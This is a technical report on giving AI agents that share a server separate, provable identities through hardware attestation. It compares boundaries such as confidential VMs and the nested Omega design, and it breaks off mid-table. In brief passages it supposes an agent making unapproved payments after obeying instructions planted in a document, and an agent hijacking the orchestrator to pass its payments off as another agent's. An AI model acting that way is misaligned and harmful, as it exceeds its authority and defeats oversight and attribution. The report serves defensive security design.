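# Attestation and Separate Identities for AI Agents That Share Hardware

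## What a separate, provable identity means when agents share a machine

An AI agent is a program that gives a task to a language model, lets the model choose the next step, and carries out that step by calling other software, such as to send an email, query a database or move money. One agent rarely needs a whole server, so companies run many agents on the same one. An outside service that gets a request from such a server has to work out which agent sent it, what software that agent runs, and whether anything else could have sent the request under that agent's name.

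Attestation is a way to answer such questions with evidence rather than promises. Hardware in the server records what software starts on it and signs the record, and someone elsewhere checks the signature before trusting the sender. Much of the published work deals with whole devices, which are an easier case than forty agents on one device. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay), for instance, describes a procedure for checking the firmware and software of network equipment.

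### One server, forty agents

Suppose a firm runs forty agents on one server. The host is the physical machine, its operating system and its hypervisor (the software that creates and runs virtual machines). An image is the packaged program from which copies start. The firm started agents 1 to 20 from image A and agents 21 to 40 from image B. Each running copy is an agent instance, with its own memory, task and permissions. Agents 17 and 18 both come from image A, so their code is identical byte for byte, but agent 17 pays invoices for one client and agent 18 pays them for another.

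Agent 17 starts paying invoices that nobody approved. The payment service's operators want to block it and let the other thirty-nine agents keep working.

If the firm gave all forty agents the same API key (a secret string that a caller attaches to every request), the payment service would log all their requests under that key, and nobody outside the firm could tell which agent sent the bad payments. The service also couldn't block that agent alone, because cancelling the key would stop all forty. A certificate for the machine (a signed document that ties a cryptographic key to the server's name) is harder to steal than a string that travels with each request, but it has the same two problems because it identifies only the server, which all forty agents share.

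According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. The figures are second-hand and probably rough, but sharing keys is clearly common.

Giving each of the forty agents its own API key makes it possible to tell them apart in the log and cancel one agent's access without affecting the rest, as long as each agent uses only its own key. But nothing ties key 17 to agent 17. Any program that can read the key can use it. If agent 18 got access to the file containing key 17, its requests to the payment service would be indistinguishable from agent 17's. Proving to an outside service that a name belongs to one running copy and nothing else is much harder than assigning separate names.

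### Four things that "identity" can mean

The question "Which agent is this?" has four correct answers: software image A, the particular copy of it that has been running since nine o'clock with the first client's invoices in memory, the server with a specific processor, and the firm that owns the agent and will have to pay if it does damage.

If the payment service mixes these up, it can bar more agents than it intends. Barring image A stops twenty agents, barring the machine stops forty, and barring the firm stops everything the firm runs anywhere. To stop a single agent, the service has to bar that agent's running instance. Even then, the firm could restart the same program under a new name an hour later, so the service also needs to know which firm is running it.

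Otsuka and colleagues divide identity slightly differently, into model, agent, workload and delegated identity. Their workload is the running instance, and their delegated identity is authority that traces back to a person or organisation. They leave out the machine, but they separate the trained model from the configured agent, which includes its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) and its access to tools. Mihalcea (2026) also observes, in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), that an agent's prompt, tools and choice of model can change while its program image stays the same, and usually change more often than the platform beneath. Agents 17 and 18 can therefore run identical code but have different instructions.

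### Signatures, certificates and hashes

A public-key signature uses a pair of keys. The holder keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. A signing function takes a message and the private key and produces a number, the signature. A checking function takes the message, the signature and the public key, and returns yes or no. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a signature that passes the check without the private key. A service with agent 17's public key can therefore confirm that a message was signed with the matching private key, but it can't confirm that agent 17 signed it, because anyone with a copy of that key can produce valid signatures.

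A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a certain public key belongs to a certain name. The reader checks the signature with the issuer's public key. That key may come with a certificate from a higher issuer, and so on up to a key the reader already trusts and has on file, called a trust anchor. A certificate identifies its holder but doesn't show what state the holder is in. As Mihalcea points out, a server that an attacker has taken over can still present a valid certificate.

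The other ingredient is the cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short fixed-length number. SHA-256, the usual choice today, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows how to construct two files with the same hash. In attestation, a measurement is the hash of a piece of software or configuration, recorded when the machine loads it. A remote party can check whether a server runs image A by comparing the measurement with the known hash of image A, without seeing the program itself.

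### How a TPM keeps a record that software cannot rewrite

A list of measurements is useless if a malicious program can edit it afterwards. The trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and records measurements, addresses this with platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choosing into a PCR and can only ask the chip to extend it. This rule is much older than the current version of the specification, the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library*, published in March 2026. Osborn and Challener (2013) describe the extend operation for the earlier TPM 1.2: the chip appends the new measurement to the old value, hashes the result, and stores the hash in the register.

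new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example repeats the process with a toy hash function, H, which takes a six-digit number and returns the remainder after division by 997. The firmware's measurement is 412, the hypervisor's is 958 and image A's is 305. The register starts at 000.

| Software loaded | Old value and measurement, joined | New register value |
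|---|---|---|
| Firmware (412) | 000412 | 412 |
| Hypervisor (958) | 412958 | 200 |
| Image A (305) | 200305 | 905 |

Anyone who knows the three measurements can redo the sums and should also get 905. This one short number represents the whole sequence, including the order in which the pieces were loaded. If image B, whose measurement is 731, replaces image A, the register ends at 334. If the same three pieces are loaded with image A before the hypervisor, it ends at 596.

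In the toy example, an attacker could use a little arithmetic to find a fake measurement that brings the register back to 905. Nobody knows how to do that with a real hash such as SHA-256. A malicious program can add entries after it has loaded, but it cannot remove the entry that records its own loading. Arthur and Challener single out this property in *Platform Configuration Registers*. The chip can also sign the register values, and a signed set of them is called a quote.

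A TPM relies on another component to send it measurements of the software. It does not inspect the software itself, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues note in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, though people often assume it does. In practice, each stage of the start-up measures the next before handing over control. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system kernel, and the kernel can go on to measure an application. If one stage supplies a false measurement, everything the later stages report is suspect.

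The chip records the history of the machine. The forty-agent server has one physical TPM, and all the agents share its single set of registers. This is why the report later discusses software versions of the chip, one for each virtual machine.

### What a trusted execution environment adds

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor's memory and execution that the hardware protects from other software on the machine, including the host's operating system and hypervisor. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of such hardware for AI agents, explains that ordinary software defences don't substitute for this protection because, without a TEE, whoever controls the hypervisor can read an agent's memory, whatever precautions the agent's program takes. A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine that runs as a TEE. AMD's version is called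 SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX.

According to Christer and Rezabek, in *Attestation Capabilities of Trusted Execution Environments in the Wild*, AMD's hardware gives each confidential VM its own memory-encryption key and records a launch digest, a hash over the memory pages and settings the VM started with. A separate security processor on the AMD chip signs a report that contains this digest and the platform's firmware version numbers. It can sign with either of two keys. AMD derives one from a secret unique to the chip and the other from a secret unique to the cloud provider. Only a signature made with the chip's key is enough by itself to identify a specific processor.

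For the moment, let each of the forty agents run in a confidential VM of its own.

### From challenge to decision

The names for the parties come from RFC 9334, an IETF architecture by Birkholz and colleagues. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier checks that evidence, and the relying party acts on the verifier's findings. The verifier relies on two other parties. An endorser, usually the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the hardware, and a reference value provider supplies the measurements expected of good software.

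In the example the attester is agent 17's confidential VM together with the security processor that signs for it. The payment service is the relying party, and it uses a checking service that it trusts as its verifier. One exchange goes like this:

1. Agent 17 asks to open a session. The payment service gets a nonce from the verifier, an unpredictable number for use on this occasion only, and passes it to the agent.
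2. Software inside agent 17's VM sends the nonce to the security processor, which returns a signed report containing the nonce, the launch digest and the firmware versions.
3. Agent 17 sends the report to the payment service. The service doesn't try to interpret it and forwards it to the verifier.
4. The verifier follows the certificates from the signing key up to AMD's root key, which it has on file. It checks that the nonce is the one it issued, and issued recently. It compares the digest with the reference value for image A and the firmware versions with the oldest it will accept.
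5. The verifier signs a result and sends it back.
6. The payment service checks the verifier's signature and applies its own rules. It might accept image A for small payments only, say. If the result satisfies the rules, it opens the session. Otherwise it refuses, and refusal is also the default when no result arrives.

RFC 9334 calls this the background-check model, after an employer who contacts a job applicant's former employer. In the passport model, agent 17 sends its evidence to the verifier itself, receives a signed result, and shows that result to any number of services. Mihalcea's draft recommends the background-check model when freshness matters most, and the passport model when speed matters most or the relying party can't reach the verifier.

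The nonce stops agent 17 from handing in yesterday's report, but it shows only that the hardware signed the report after the verifier picked the nonce. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the signed values may be much older. A launch digest dates from the start of the VM, perhaps three weeks ago. If agent 17 read a poisoned document yesterday and has been following its instructions ever since, the digest still matches image A. Repeating the attestation often shortens the time in which a change can go unnoticed, but Mihalcea concedes that it cannot eliminate that time completely.

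### Why agents 17 and 18 look the same

So the payment service has opened its session. In terms of the four senses of identity, it has learned the following.

| Sense of "identity" | Does the signed report prove it? |
|---|---|
| Software image | Yes, as of launch. Prompts and settings that arrive later escape it unless something measures them too |
| Machine | Partly. The chip's own key points to one processor; the provider's key shows only genuine hardware at that provider |
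| Running instance | No |
| Person or company responsible | No |

The last row requires an ordinary register of who owns what, which no processor can supply. RFC 9334 gives the example of a company that checks laptops before letting them onto its network. The company wants to admit only its own laptops, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer, so it needs something specific to the device, such as a public key that it has on file.

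The running instance is harder to identify. If agent 18 repeats the exchange, its launch digest is the same as agent 17's because they run the same code, and its signing key is the same because the chip they share derives that key from a single root. The nonces differ, but the verifier generates them, so they don't distinguish the agents. Another copy of image A that somebody had just started on the server would also pass. This kind of attestation also gives the payment service no way to bar agent 17 alone, since agent 17 can keep producing valid evidence for as long as image A is acceptable.

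The problem is worse if the evidence isn't linked to the connection it arrives over, because a program with no protection at all could accept the nonce, pass it to agent 18, and submit agent 18's report as its own. Mihalcea's draft therefore treats a cryptographic link between evidence and connection as essential, and cites a serious 2026 vulnerability (CVE-2026-33697) as an example of what can happen without one.

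The hardware is meant to give two copies of the same program the same measurement, because a measurement that differed between them would be useless for recognising the program. Telling the copies apart requires a private key that exists only inside agent 17's environment, evidence that ties the key to that environment, and an issuer that records which key belongs to agent 17. The signed report can provide that evidence because it has room for data from the software inside the environment. Otsuka and colleagues argue that because anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, no one can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without tying it to hardware. That seems right, but the example shows that hardware alone isn't enough.

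### Who might cheat

How much attestation and identity separation is worth having depends on whom one distrusts. Forough and colleagues distinguish outside attackers, compromised tenants of the same machine, malicious infrastructure operators and compromised fellow agents. For forty agents on one server, it helps to treat compromised tenants and fellow agents as one category and to add the agent itself as another possible threat.

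**An outsider with a stolen key** is the mildest case and probably the most familiar. If agent 17 identifies itself with an API key, a thief who has the key can impersonate it from anywhere. A private key that never leaves protected hardware removes most of the problem. The payment service still has to confirm that the key is stored this way because, as Mihalcea notes, a normal secure connection proves that the other side has the private key but not where it keeps the key.

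**The agent itself** may be at fault. Suppose somebody hides instructions in a document, and agent 17 reads them and starts following them, still using its own genuine key. An agent may also sign things for other programs that ask it to. In both cases, every check described above still passes. A separate identity doesn't prevent this, but it lets the payment service identify which agent's payments to stop.

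**The host's operator** controls the hypervisor and can start extra copies of image A, stop and restart agents, and open the machine's case. A firm that runs its own agents in its own locked room may reasonably trust its operator. RFC 9334 allows for such a decision, and suggests that a verifier may choose to trust only particular devices, since physical possession makes several attacks possible. But to the payment service, the operator is the firm itself, which has a motive to make one agent look like another when complaints come in.

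An agent can endanger its neighbour without any special access if the isolation between them is weak. Agents 17 and 18 run the same program, so if a key-handling service decides by measurement alone, agent 18 qualifies for agent 17's key. If both run under one operating system, a single flaw in that system could let agent 18 reach every key on it. How likely that is depends on what separates the two agents. The example has so far assumed a confidential VM for each agent, but that is only one option, and a resource-intensive one.

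## Choosing the boundary: one protected machine per agent, or many agents in one

The boundary around an agent keeps other software from accessing its memory. It also determines whom outsiders must trust to tell them which agent is which. A firm could isolate its forty agents from one another perfectly, and a payment service could still have only the firm's word that a request came from agent 17.

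### Boundaries that trust the host

The arrangement with the least overhead is to run every agent as an ordinary process (a running program with its own memory) under the host's operating system. The kernel, the operating system's core, stops agent 18 from reading agent 17's memory. But all forty agents depend on the same kernel, and many of them run shell commands. Forough and colleagues cite a test in which more than 75% of malicious shell commands succeeded against agents running without isolation.

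A container is a process with a restricted view of the machine's files, network and other processes. It still uses the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw can expose every container on the server. An ordinary small virtual machine, or micro-VM, has its own kernel, and an agent that takes over that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor to reach other VMs. *Tracekit Box* (2026) runs agents in micro-VMs and assumes that everything inside the VM is hostile. It trusts the host, the program on it that signs records, and the person who approves connections.

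The payment service has no reason to trust that host. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that an ordinary VM gives no protection against its own hypervisor. The operator could therefore copy agent 17's key out of memory. Only the operator can tell an outsider which VM holds agent 17.

### Boundaries that shut the host out

Confidential containers bring the protection of a confidential VM to Kubernetes, a widely used system that starts and supervises containers on groups of servers and bundles them into units called pods. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes giving each pod its own lightweight confidential VM without rewriting the applications inside. Containers in the same pod share that VM, so agents 17 and 18 must run in different pods to have separate VMs.

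After the VM starts, it downloads and unpacks the container image. This hides the image from the host, but it also means the launch digest can't cover it. Something inside the VM therefore has to check the image and link that check to the signed attestation evidence. *Parma* (2023) uses an attested execution policy to control which containers may run. In its benchmarks, this typically added less than 1% overhead beyond that of the protected environment itself.

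An enclave is narrower, protecting a region inside one process even from the operating system. Intel's SGX is the best-known version. Little code needs to be trusted, but moving a whole agent into an enclave is awkward because an agent usually comes with an interpreter and dozens of libraries, and constantly needs files and network connections. A firm could put only agent 17's key in an enclave. A thief then couldn't copy the key, but the enclave would sign for any program able to call it. Enclaves also can't share memory with one another, which *TEEMATE* (2024) gives as the reason containers with one enclave each need more memory. These containers also start more slowly, because the system has to create each enclave first.

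The remaining option is to put many agents inside one confidential VM and separate them there. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, Omega, and compares it with containers, ordinary VMs and a confidential VM for every agent. The start-up times in this table come from the paper's tests.

| Boundary | Keeps out | Leaves open | Who identifies the individual agent | Cost |
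|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Neighbours, while the kernel holds | Kernel flaws; the operator | Host operating system | Almost nothing |
| Container | Neighbours, with less of the machine in view | Kernel flaws; the operator | Container software and host | About 0.03 s to start |
| Ordinary small VM | Neighbours that control their own kernel | Hypervisor flaws; the operator | The operator, through the hypervisor | One kernel per agent; about 6.5 s for a full-size VM |
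| Confidential container | Other pods; an operator reading memory | Other containers in the pod | Processor for the VM, software inside it for the container | One VM per pod |
| Confidential VM per agent | Other agents; an operator reading memory | Flaws in the agent's own software | Processor, once a key is tied to the VM | 18.12 s to start; about 500 per host |
| Enclave | Other programs, the agent's own operating system and the operator | Flaws in the protected code | Processor, once a key is tied to the enclave | Adapting the program; memory that enclaves can't share |
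| Many agents in one confidential VM | An operator reading memory; neighbours, while the inner platform holds | Flaws in the inner platform, which expose every agent | Orchestrator inside the VM | About 0.1 s per agent |

None of these boundaries stops agent 17 from obeying a malicious instruction in an invoice. The operator can also switch off any of them. NVIDIA says confidential containers don't cover application flaws or loss of service.

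### How Omega puts many agents in one confidential VM

Bodea and colleagues argue against using one confidential VM per agent. AMD's SEV-SNP allows only about 500 on a host. Each VM carries a full operating system, takes many seconds to boot, and has to encrypt its messages to the others. Dividing the GPU doesn't scale either, since NVIDIA's partitioning scheme allows, for example, seven instances on one device.

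Omega relies on a feature of AMD's processors called VM privilege levels (VMPLs). A confidential VM can have four, numbered from 0, the most privileged, to 3. For each page of memory, the hardware keeps a table entry that records the page's owner and what software at each level may do with the page. Software at level 0 can change the permissions of the other three levels, which can't change level 0's permissions.

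Omega runs a small trusted monitor at level 0. The monitor sets the memory permissions and contains a virtual TPM (a TPM implemented in software) that records what the VM loads as it boots.

Level 1 holds the Trusted Agent Platform and the orchestrator. The platform creates the agents' sandboxes and controls storage and the GPU. The orchestrator starts agents, relays their messages, checks those messages against policies and produces attestation reports.

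The agents run at level 2, each in a sandbox that Bodea and colleagues call a trustlet. A trustlet has its own address space and no direct access to the network or disk. To send a payment request, agent 17 has to ask the level above.

Four levels can't separate forty agents from each other. Agents 17 and 18 both run at level 2, where the hardware stops either of them from reaching into the orchestrator. But agent 17 is kept from reading agent 18's memory by page tables (the lists that map a program's addresses to physical memory), which the platform software at level 1 sets up. In the prototype, that platform is Linux and the orchestrator is a Python program, so there is a lot of code where a mistake could let one agent reach another.

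**The language model** runs as one copy, shared by all the agents that use it. The model service is a special trustlet at level 2, and the agents can't read its weights. An agent places its prompt in shared memory, the orchestrator checks the request, and the service processes prompts from several agents in one batch. Agents that need a specialised model can use a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that the service applies to the common model.

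A confidential VM protects the processor's memory but not the GPU's, so Omega uses an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. Before sending the GPU any data, the platform checks its identity, firmware version and confidential-computing capabilities. It then sets up a connection with SPDM, a protocol in which the two sides authenticate each other with certificates. They agree on a secret key through a Diffie–Hellman exchange and use it to encrypt all data between them. The GPU rejects requests from outside this channel, including the host's. This protects well against the operator, but all forty agents reach the GPU as a single client, so only the orchestrator can match a prompt to the agent that sent it.

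The orchestrator also enforces rules on what agents may do. A rule can limit an agent to certain tools, servers and arguments, cap the number of calls, or require a person's consent. Bodea and colleagues tested such rules against five kinds of attack, each with 20 user prompts and a planted malicious instruction. About 98% of the attacks worked without the rules and none worked with them. But they wrote each rule for the attack it had to stop, which makes the result less impressive. For one kind of attack, which changed a transfer amount, the zero also depends on the user refusing to confirm. The attacks also cut the share of prompts that led the largest model to a correct tool call from 99% to 71.2%, and the rules raised it only to 81%. For agent 17, a rule could list the approved payees. It would stop payments to anyone else, but not a payment of the wrong amount to a listed supplier.

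### Differential attestation, step by step

Attesting everything from scratch for each agent would take longer than many agents' tasks. Omega's protocol, which Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation, measures the parts that stay the same once and adds only what is new. It works like this:

1. The processor measures the trusted monitor when the VM starts. The monitor loads the guest firmware, which loads the platform. The boot process records the hash of each in the virtual TPM and continues only if it matches a reference value stored in the monitor.
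2. The platform attests the GPU and opens the encrypted channel to it.
3. On first use, a user sends a nonce. The attestation service inside the VM creates a Diffie–Hellman key pair and asks AMD's security processor for a signed report. It has the processor include the user's nonce, the hash of the GPU's own report and the hash of the new public key.
4. The user receives both reports, the public key and the virtual TPM's measurements, and checks them. The user then creates a key pair and completes the exchange. From here on, the shared key encrypts the user's requests, and this user doesn't repeat steps 3 and 4.
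5. The user sends a task with a policy and a fresh nonce. If nobody has run the application before, Omega fetches its code, model, adapters and built-in policy from a registry. The service measures each of them and keeps the results in protected memory.
6. The agent does the task. Omega then measures the input, the user's policy and the result, combines these with the stored measurements and the nonce, and returns the report together with the result.

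AMD's hardware signs a report only in step 3. No new hardware report covers the agent in step 6, so the user relies on Omega's software to have measured the right things.

In their tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 s, the model 15.6 s and an agent 1.6 s, averaged over 100 runs, with about 0.2 s more for each task's input and output. Attesting the platform, model and agent separately for each of forty agents would take 40 × (8.3 + 15.6 + 1.6) = 1,020 s. If the forty agents share one platform and one model and run from two agent images, attesting each component once takes 8.3 + 15.6 + 2 × 1.6 = 27.1 s, plus 0.2 s per task.

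Bodea and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs about security protocols. Their imagined attacker controls the network and can read, change or drop any message, and the model allows any number of users and Omega instances at the same time. Without the time stamps, the first property is:

AttU(U, c, s) ⟹ AttG(c, s) ∧ ¬K(s)

If user U accepts key s after attesting a platform with configuration c, then a genuine Omega instance with that configuration did set up s with some user, and the attacker never learns s. The other property concerns results:

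AttD(U, r, d, c) ∧ Req(r, a) ⟹ Exe(d, r, c, a) ∧ ¬K(r) ∧ ¬K(d)

Here r is a request that calls for application a, and d is the result. If the user accepts the report, then a genuine instance computed d earlier for r using a, and the attacker knows neither r nor d. Tamarin proved both properties in about 200 seconds.

The proof covers messages but doesn't cover the monitor's code, the page tables or the separation between agents. It assumes that VM and GPU attestation works and that the channel to the registry is secure, and it uses separate models for platform attestation and agent execution.

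It also doesn't help much with the problem from the previous section. Those formulas have symbols for users, keys, requests, results and configurations, but none for a running copy. Agents 17 and 18 use the same application configuration, so their reports differ only where their inputs, policies or results differ. Omega gives each launched agent an identifier, but Bodea and colleagues don't list it among the contents of the report. Adding it would probably be easy, but an outsider would still have to trust the orchestrator to assign identifiers correctly.

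### What the Omega measurements support

Bodea and colleagues ran their tests on a server with two 96-core AMD processors, 1.5 TB of memory and one H100. Their prototype lacks VMPL isolation, and they measured it without trusted boot, so none of the speed figures come from a system with the protection described above. Their security assumptions also exclude side channels, physical attacks and denial of service.

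The Omega paper estimates the delay added by switching between privilege levels. One round trip took 24,465 processor cycles, or about 0.01 ms. An agent calls the platform three times when it starts and twice per turn, and each call needs two switches. From this, the paper calculates an extra delay of 0.005% to 0.03%, counting only the switches. *The Road to Trust* (2024) describes enclaves inside an SEV-SNP VM that use the privilege levels on real hardware. Their overhead was under 2% for work that mostly computes but reached up to 15.68% for work that mostly reads and writes. Enclaves and trustlets are different, so this result can't be used to predict Omega's overhead. But agents read and write a lot, so 0.03% looks optimistic.

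Omega does best on start-up time. It started an agent in 0.1 s, 181.2 times faster than a confidential VM, which took 18.12 s to boot. A container started 3.3 times faster than Omega. The 181-fold ratio depends on a slow baseline, though. *Reducio* (2026) lists boot times for confidential VMs from 325 to 6,803 ms, and Omega is only about three times faster than the fastest of those. The comparison is rough because the machines and guest systems differ, but a firm that already runs a trimmed-down confidential VM shouldn't expect a gain close to 181-fold.

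To compare memory use, Bodea and colleagues ran growing numbers of agents side by side, each an idle Python loop. Omega needed 10.55 times less memory than confidential VMs and 5.66 times less than ordinary VMs, but 1.54 GiB more than containers. An idle loop is the most favourable case for sharing, because operating systems use almost all the memory.

The results on real tasks are more modest. On WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use websites, Omega took 5% to 20% less time per turn than confidential VMs, but on average 7% more than ordinary VMs and 36% more than containers. Part of the extra time comes from the GPU's confidential mode, which the ordinary VMs and containers didn't use. The figures exclude the time for taking measurements. Bodea and colleagues claim that Omega matches non-confidential systems, which is hard to reconcile with taking 36% longer than containers. They also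 claim a more than tenfold cut in communication delay between agents, but they measured a three- to sevenfold cut for single messages and at most a 7.4-fold cut for chains of agents.

They also simulated 64 servers, 10,000 agents and about a million requests. When each agent had its own confidential VM, one in a hundred waited at least 38 s for its turn, 22.5 times longer than with containers. The median wait was 1.8 s. Most of the delay therefore affects agents that are not yet running, so a firm whose agents run all day would hardly notice it.

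### Separate VMs that share memory

Communication between confidential VMs is slow because they share no private memory. Anything agent 17 sends to agent 18 has to pass through memory that the hypervisor can read, so both VMs spend time on encryption. *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), where confidential VMs are called realms.

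On CCA, the hardware separates all realms from the host, and trusted firmware called the Realm Management Monitor separates the realms from each other. CAEC changes this firmware so that two realms can share a region of memory that the hypervisor can't reach. One realm creates the region and names the realm it will share with. The firmware maps the memory into both only after the second realm names the first in return. The first realm can withdraw access at any time. These changes added 1,825 lines to the firmware, about 6%.

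For this to work, each realm must be able to identify the other realm it is dealing with, and CCA had no suitable identifier. The firmware identified realms by a memory address that the hypervisor supplies, so a malicious host could shut a realm down, start another at the same address, and pass it off as the original. CAEC's firmware instead gives every realm a fresh identifier when it is created and includes it in the signed attestation token. If agents 17 and 18 ran in two such realms, their evidence would differ even though their code is the same. Someone would still have to record which identifier belongs to agent 17, but the operator couldn't swap the two undetected.

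CAEC used 25 to 209 times fewer processor cycles than sending messages encrypted with the OpenSSL library through ordinary shared memory, with the largest savings on the largest messages. Sharing one language model between realms also cut total memory use, by 16.6% for a small model and two realms and by 44.4% for a larger model and three realms. No commercial processor supported CCA at the time, so Abdollahi and colleagues used Arm's simulator to check that CAEC works and a cheap development board to measure its speed. The board imitates CCA in software without the hardware memory checks, so the timings are approximate.

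AMD's processors can't do the same without new hardware, because they record a single owner for each protected page and check it on every access. Abdollahi and colleagues know of no such hardware obstacle in Intel's TDX, but Intel would have to change its trusted TDX software module. For now, a firm with AMD servers can either run agents in separate confidential VMs that encrypt their messages or let them share memory inside one VM, as in Omega.

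*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) uses CAEC to build an agent system for phones and other personal devices. It splits a single agent so that the agent program, the language model and each outside application run in separate realms, because different companies supply them and none wants the others to see its code, prompts or weights. Each company checks the attestation of its own realm before sending its secrets there, and the realms then communicate through CAEC's shared memory.

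The tests covered two agents, a chatbot and a travel planner, with two small models on the same kind of board. Over nine typical queries, the median time from question to answer was at most 5.14% longer than with ordinary processes and 2.52% longer than with ordinary VMs. A single chatbot answer took between 93 and 290 s because the board is slow and has no accelerator that the realm can use. The shared-memory step added only about 0.03 s, so nearly all of the extra time came from running the model inside a realm. These results are encouraging for the design, but the setup used two realms and one agent at a time, so they don't show how it would perform with forty agents.

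### Who vouches for agent 17

With a confidential VM for each agent, the processor signs a report about agent 17's own VM. The payment service needs to trust the chip, its firmware and image A. In a nested design the processor signs a report about the outer VM, which shows that a particular monitor started there. The monitor's virtual TPM shows that a particular platform and orchestrator followed. Everything the payment service learns about agent 17 after that comes from the orchestrator. **The hardware vouches for the orchestrator, and the orchestrator vouches for each agent.**

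Suppose agent 17 exploits a flaw in the orchestrator to take it over. Agent 17 can then have its own payments reported as agent 18's. The hardware evidence still looks right because it dates from when the VM started. Bodea and colleagues acknowledge that Omega doesn't defend against a component that is compromised after passing its check. With separate VMs, taking over agent 17's VM gives the attacker control of only agent 17, unless the hardware protection also fails.

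Martinez, in *Agentic AI Security is moving fast. Here’s where to start*, written for the industry group Confidential Computing Consortium, says that the silicon replaces the hypervisor, host operating system and cloud operator in the trust boundary. A nested system's trust boundary must also include the orchestrator and the platform, which in Omega's case means including Linux.

However, there is always some software between the hardware and the agent. On Arm, about 29,000 lines of firmware separate one realm from another. One company publishes that firmware for everyone, many people can examine it, and it does little besides isolation. An orchestrator, by contrast, starts agents, reads their messages and interprets policies, and the firm under suspicion may have written it. Relying on an orchestrator seems reasonable if independent experts have reviewed it and its measurement is public,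 but if the firm modified it last week, the payment service has to rely mostly on the firm's word.

Because the orchestrator sees every request, it can also do things that hardware can't: block a payment, stop agent 17 at once, and keep a log that agent 17 can't edit. In the CAEC paper, Abdollahi and colleagues raise the separate objection that every party in such a hierarchy has to trust the component at the top, which doesn't suit agents from companies that distrust one another.

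Running the supervisor in a separate VM removes some of the risk. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent one confidential VM and puts its supervisor in another, so an agent that takes over its whole VM still can't change the supervisor's rules. This design doubles the number of VMs and so far exists only as a prototype on an Arm development board.

### A rule, and forty agents

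The comparison suggests a fairly simple rule:

1. If everyone who relies on the agents also trusts whoever runs the host, use containers, or small VMs for agents that run code from strangers.
2. Otherwise, give an agent its own confidential VM, or its own pod with confidential containers, if an outsider must be able to single it out without trusting the firm's orchestrator.
3. Put agents together in one confidential VM if they are too many or too short-lived for that, and only if they work for the same client. A failure of the orchestrator then harms one client.

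The payment service doesn't trust the firm, and agents 17 and 18 handle money for different clients, so the rule favors separate confidential VMs. The firm would need to calculate whether it can afford forty of them.

Omega's memory results are ratios, so estimating its memory use in gigabytes requires a figure from another source. In *Trusted Container Extensions for Container-based Confidential Computing* (2022), a protected VM for containers needed 1 GB to boot and load an encrypted image. Forty of these VMs, one per agent, would need 40 GB. Dividing by Omega's ratio of 10.55 gives about 3.8 GB. The two sources are reasonably consistent. If Omega's fixed memory use is around 1.6 GB, the remaining 2.2 GB is about 55 MB per agent, which is believable for an idle Python program.

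Agents that do real work need more space for documents and conversation history. If each uses another 0.5 GB, both designs grow by 20 GB. The language model doesn't add to the difference between the designs, because both can run one copy for all the agents.

| | Forty confidential VMs | Forty agents in one confidential VM |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, idle | 40 × 1 GB = 40 GB | 40 ÷ 10.55 ≈ 3.8 GB |
| Memory, with 0.5 GB of work each | 60 GB | 23.8 GB |
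| Starting all, one after another | 40 × 18.12 s ≈ 725 s | 18.12 s + 40 × 0.1 s ≈ 22 s |
| Restarting agent 17 alone | 18.12 s | 0.1 s |

The nested design is better in every row, but its memory advantage falls from 10.55-fold to 2.5-fold once the agents are working. On a server like the one in Omega's tests, 60 GB is 4% of the memory, and forty VMs plus one for the model are far below the limit of about 500. Starting everything takes 12 minutes in the worst case. Starting several VMs at once would shorten that, and with the fastest boot time in *Reducio*, even starting them one by one would take only 13 s. If the agents run for weeks, as accounts-payable agents plausibly do, none of this matters much.

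So the firm should pay for forty confidential VMs. If it had a thousand agents that each lasted a minute, they wouldn't fit under the limit, and an 18-second boot would take up almost a third of each agent's lifetime. The firm would then do better with one outer VM per client, which would still keep agents 17 and 18 from sharing an orchestrator.

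## Tying a key to one running agent

The firm now has forty confidential VMs, but agent 17 still needs its own private key and evidence that ties the key to its VM. So far the payment service has used only the launch digest, the firmware versions and a nonce from the signed report. Some of the report's other fields can differ between two copies of the same program.

### Which report fields can differ

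A value that the host chooses can label an agent, but it proves nothing to someone who distrusts the host. The table therefore lists who sets each field.

| Field | Who sets it | Can a dishonest host choose it? | Agents 17 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AMD SEV-SNP** | | | |
| Measurement | Firmware, from the memory the VM starts with | Only by loading different software | Same |
| Host data | Host, at launch | Yes | Whatever the host picks |
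| Family ID and image ID | The VM's owner, in a signed block | Not without the owner's key, but it can reuse a block | Whatever the owner picks |
| Report ID | Firmware, at random | No | Different |
| Chip ID | The processor | No, but it can blank the field | Same |
| Report data | Software inside the VM | No | Whatever that software writes |
| **Intel TDX** | | | |
| Build-time register | Intel's TDX module, from the memory the VM starts with | Only by loading different software | Same |
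| Runtime registers | Software inside the VM, by extending them | No | Same, unless the software adds something specific |
| Owner and configuration fields | Host, at creation | Yes | Whatever the host picks |
| Report data | Software inside the VM | No | Whatever that software writes |
| **Arm CCA** | | | |
| Personalisation value | Host, at creation | Yes | Whatever the host picks |

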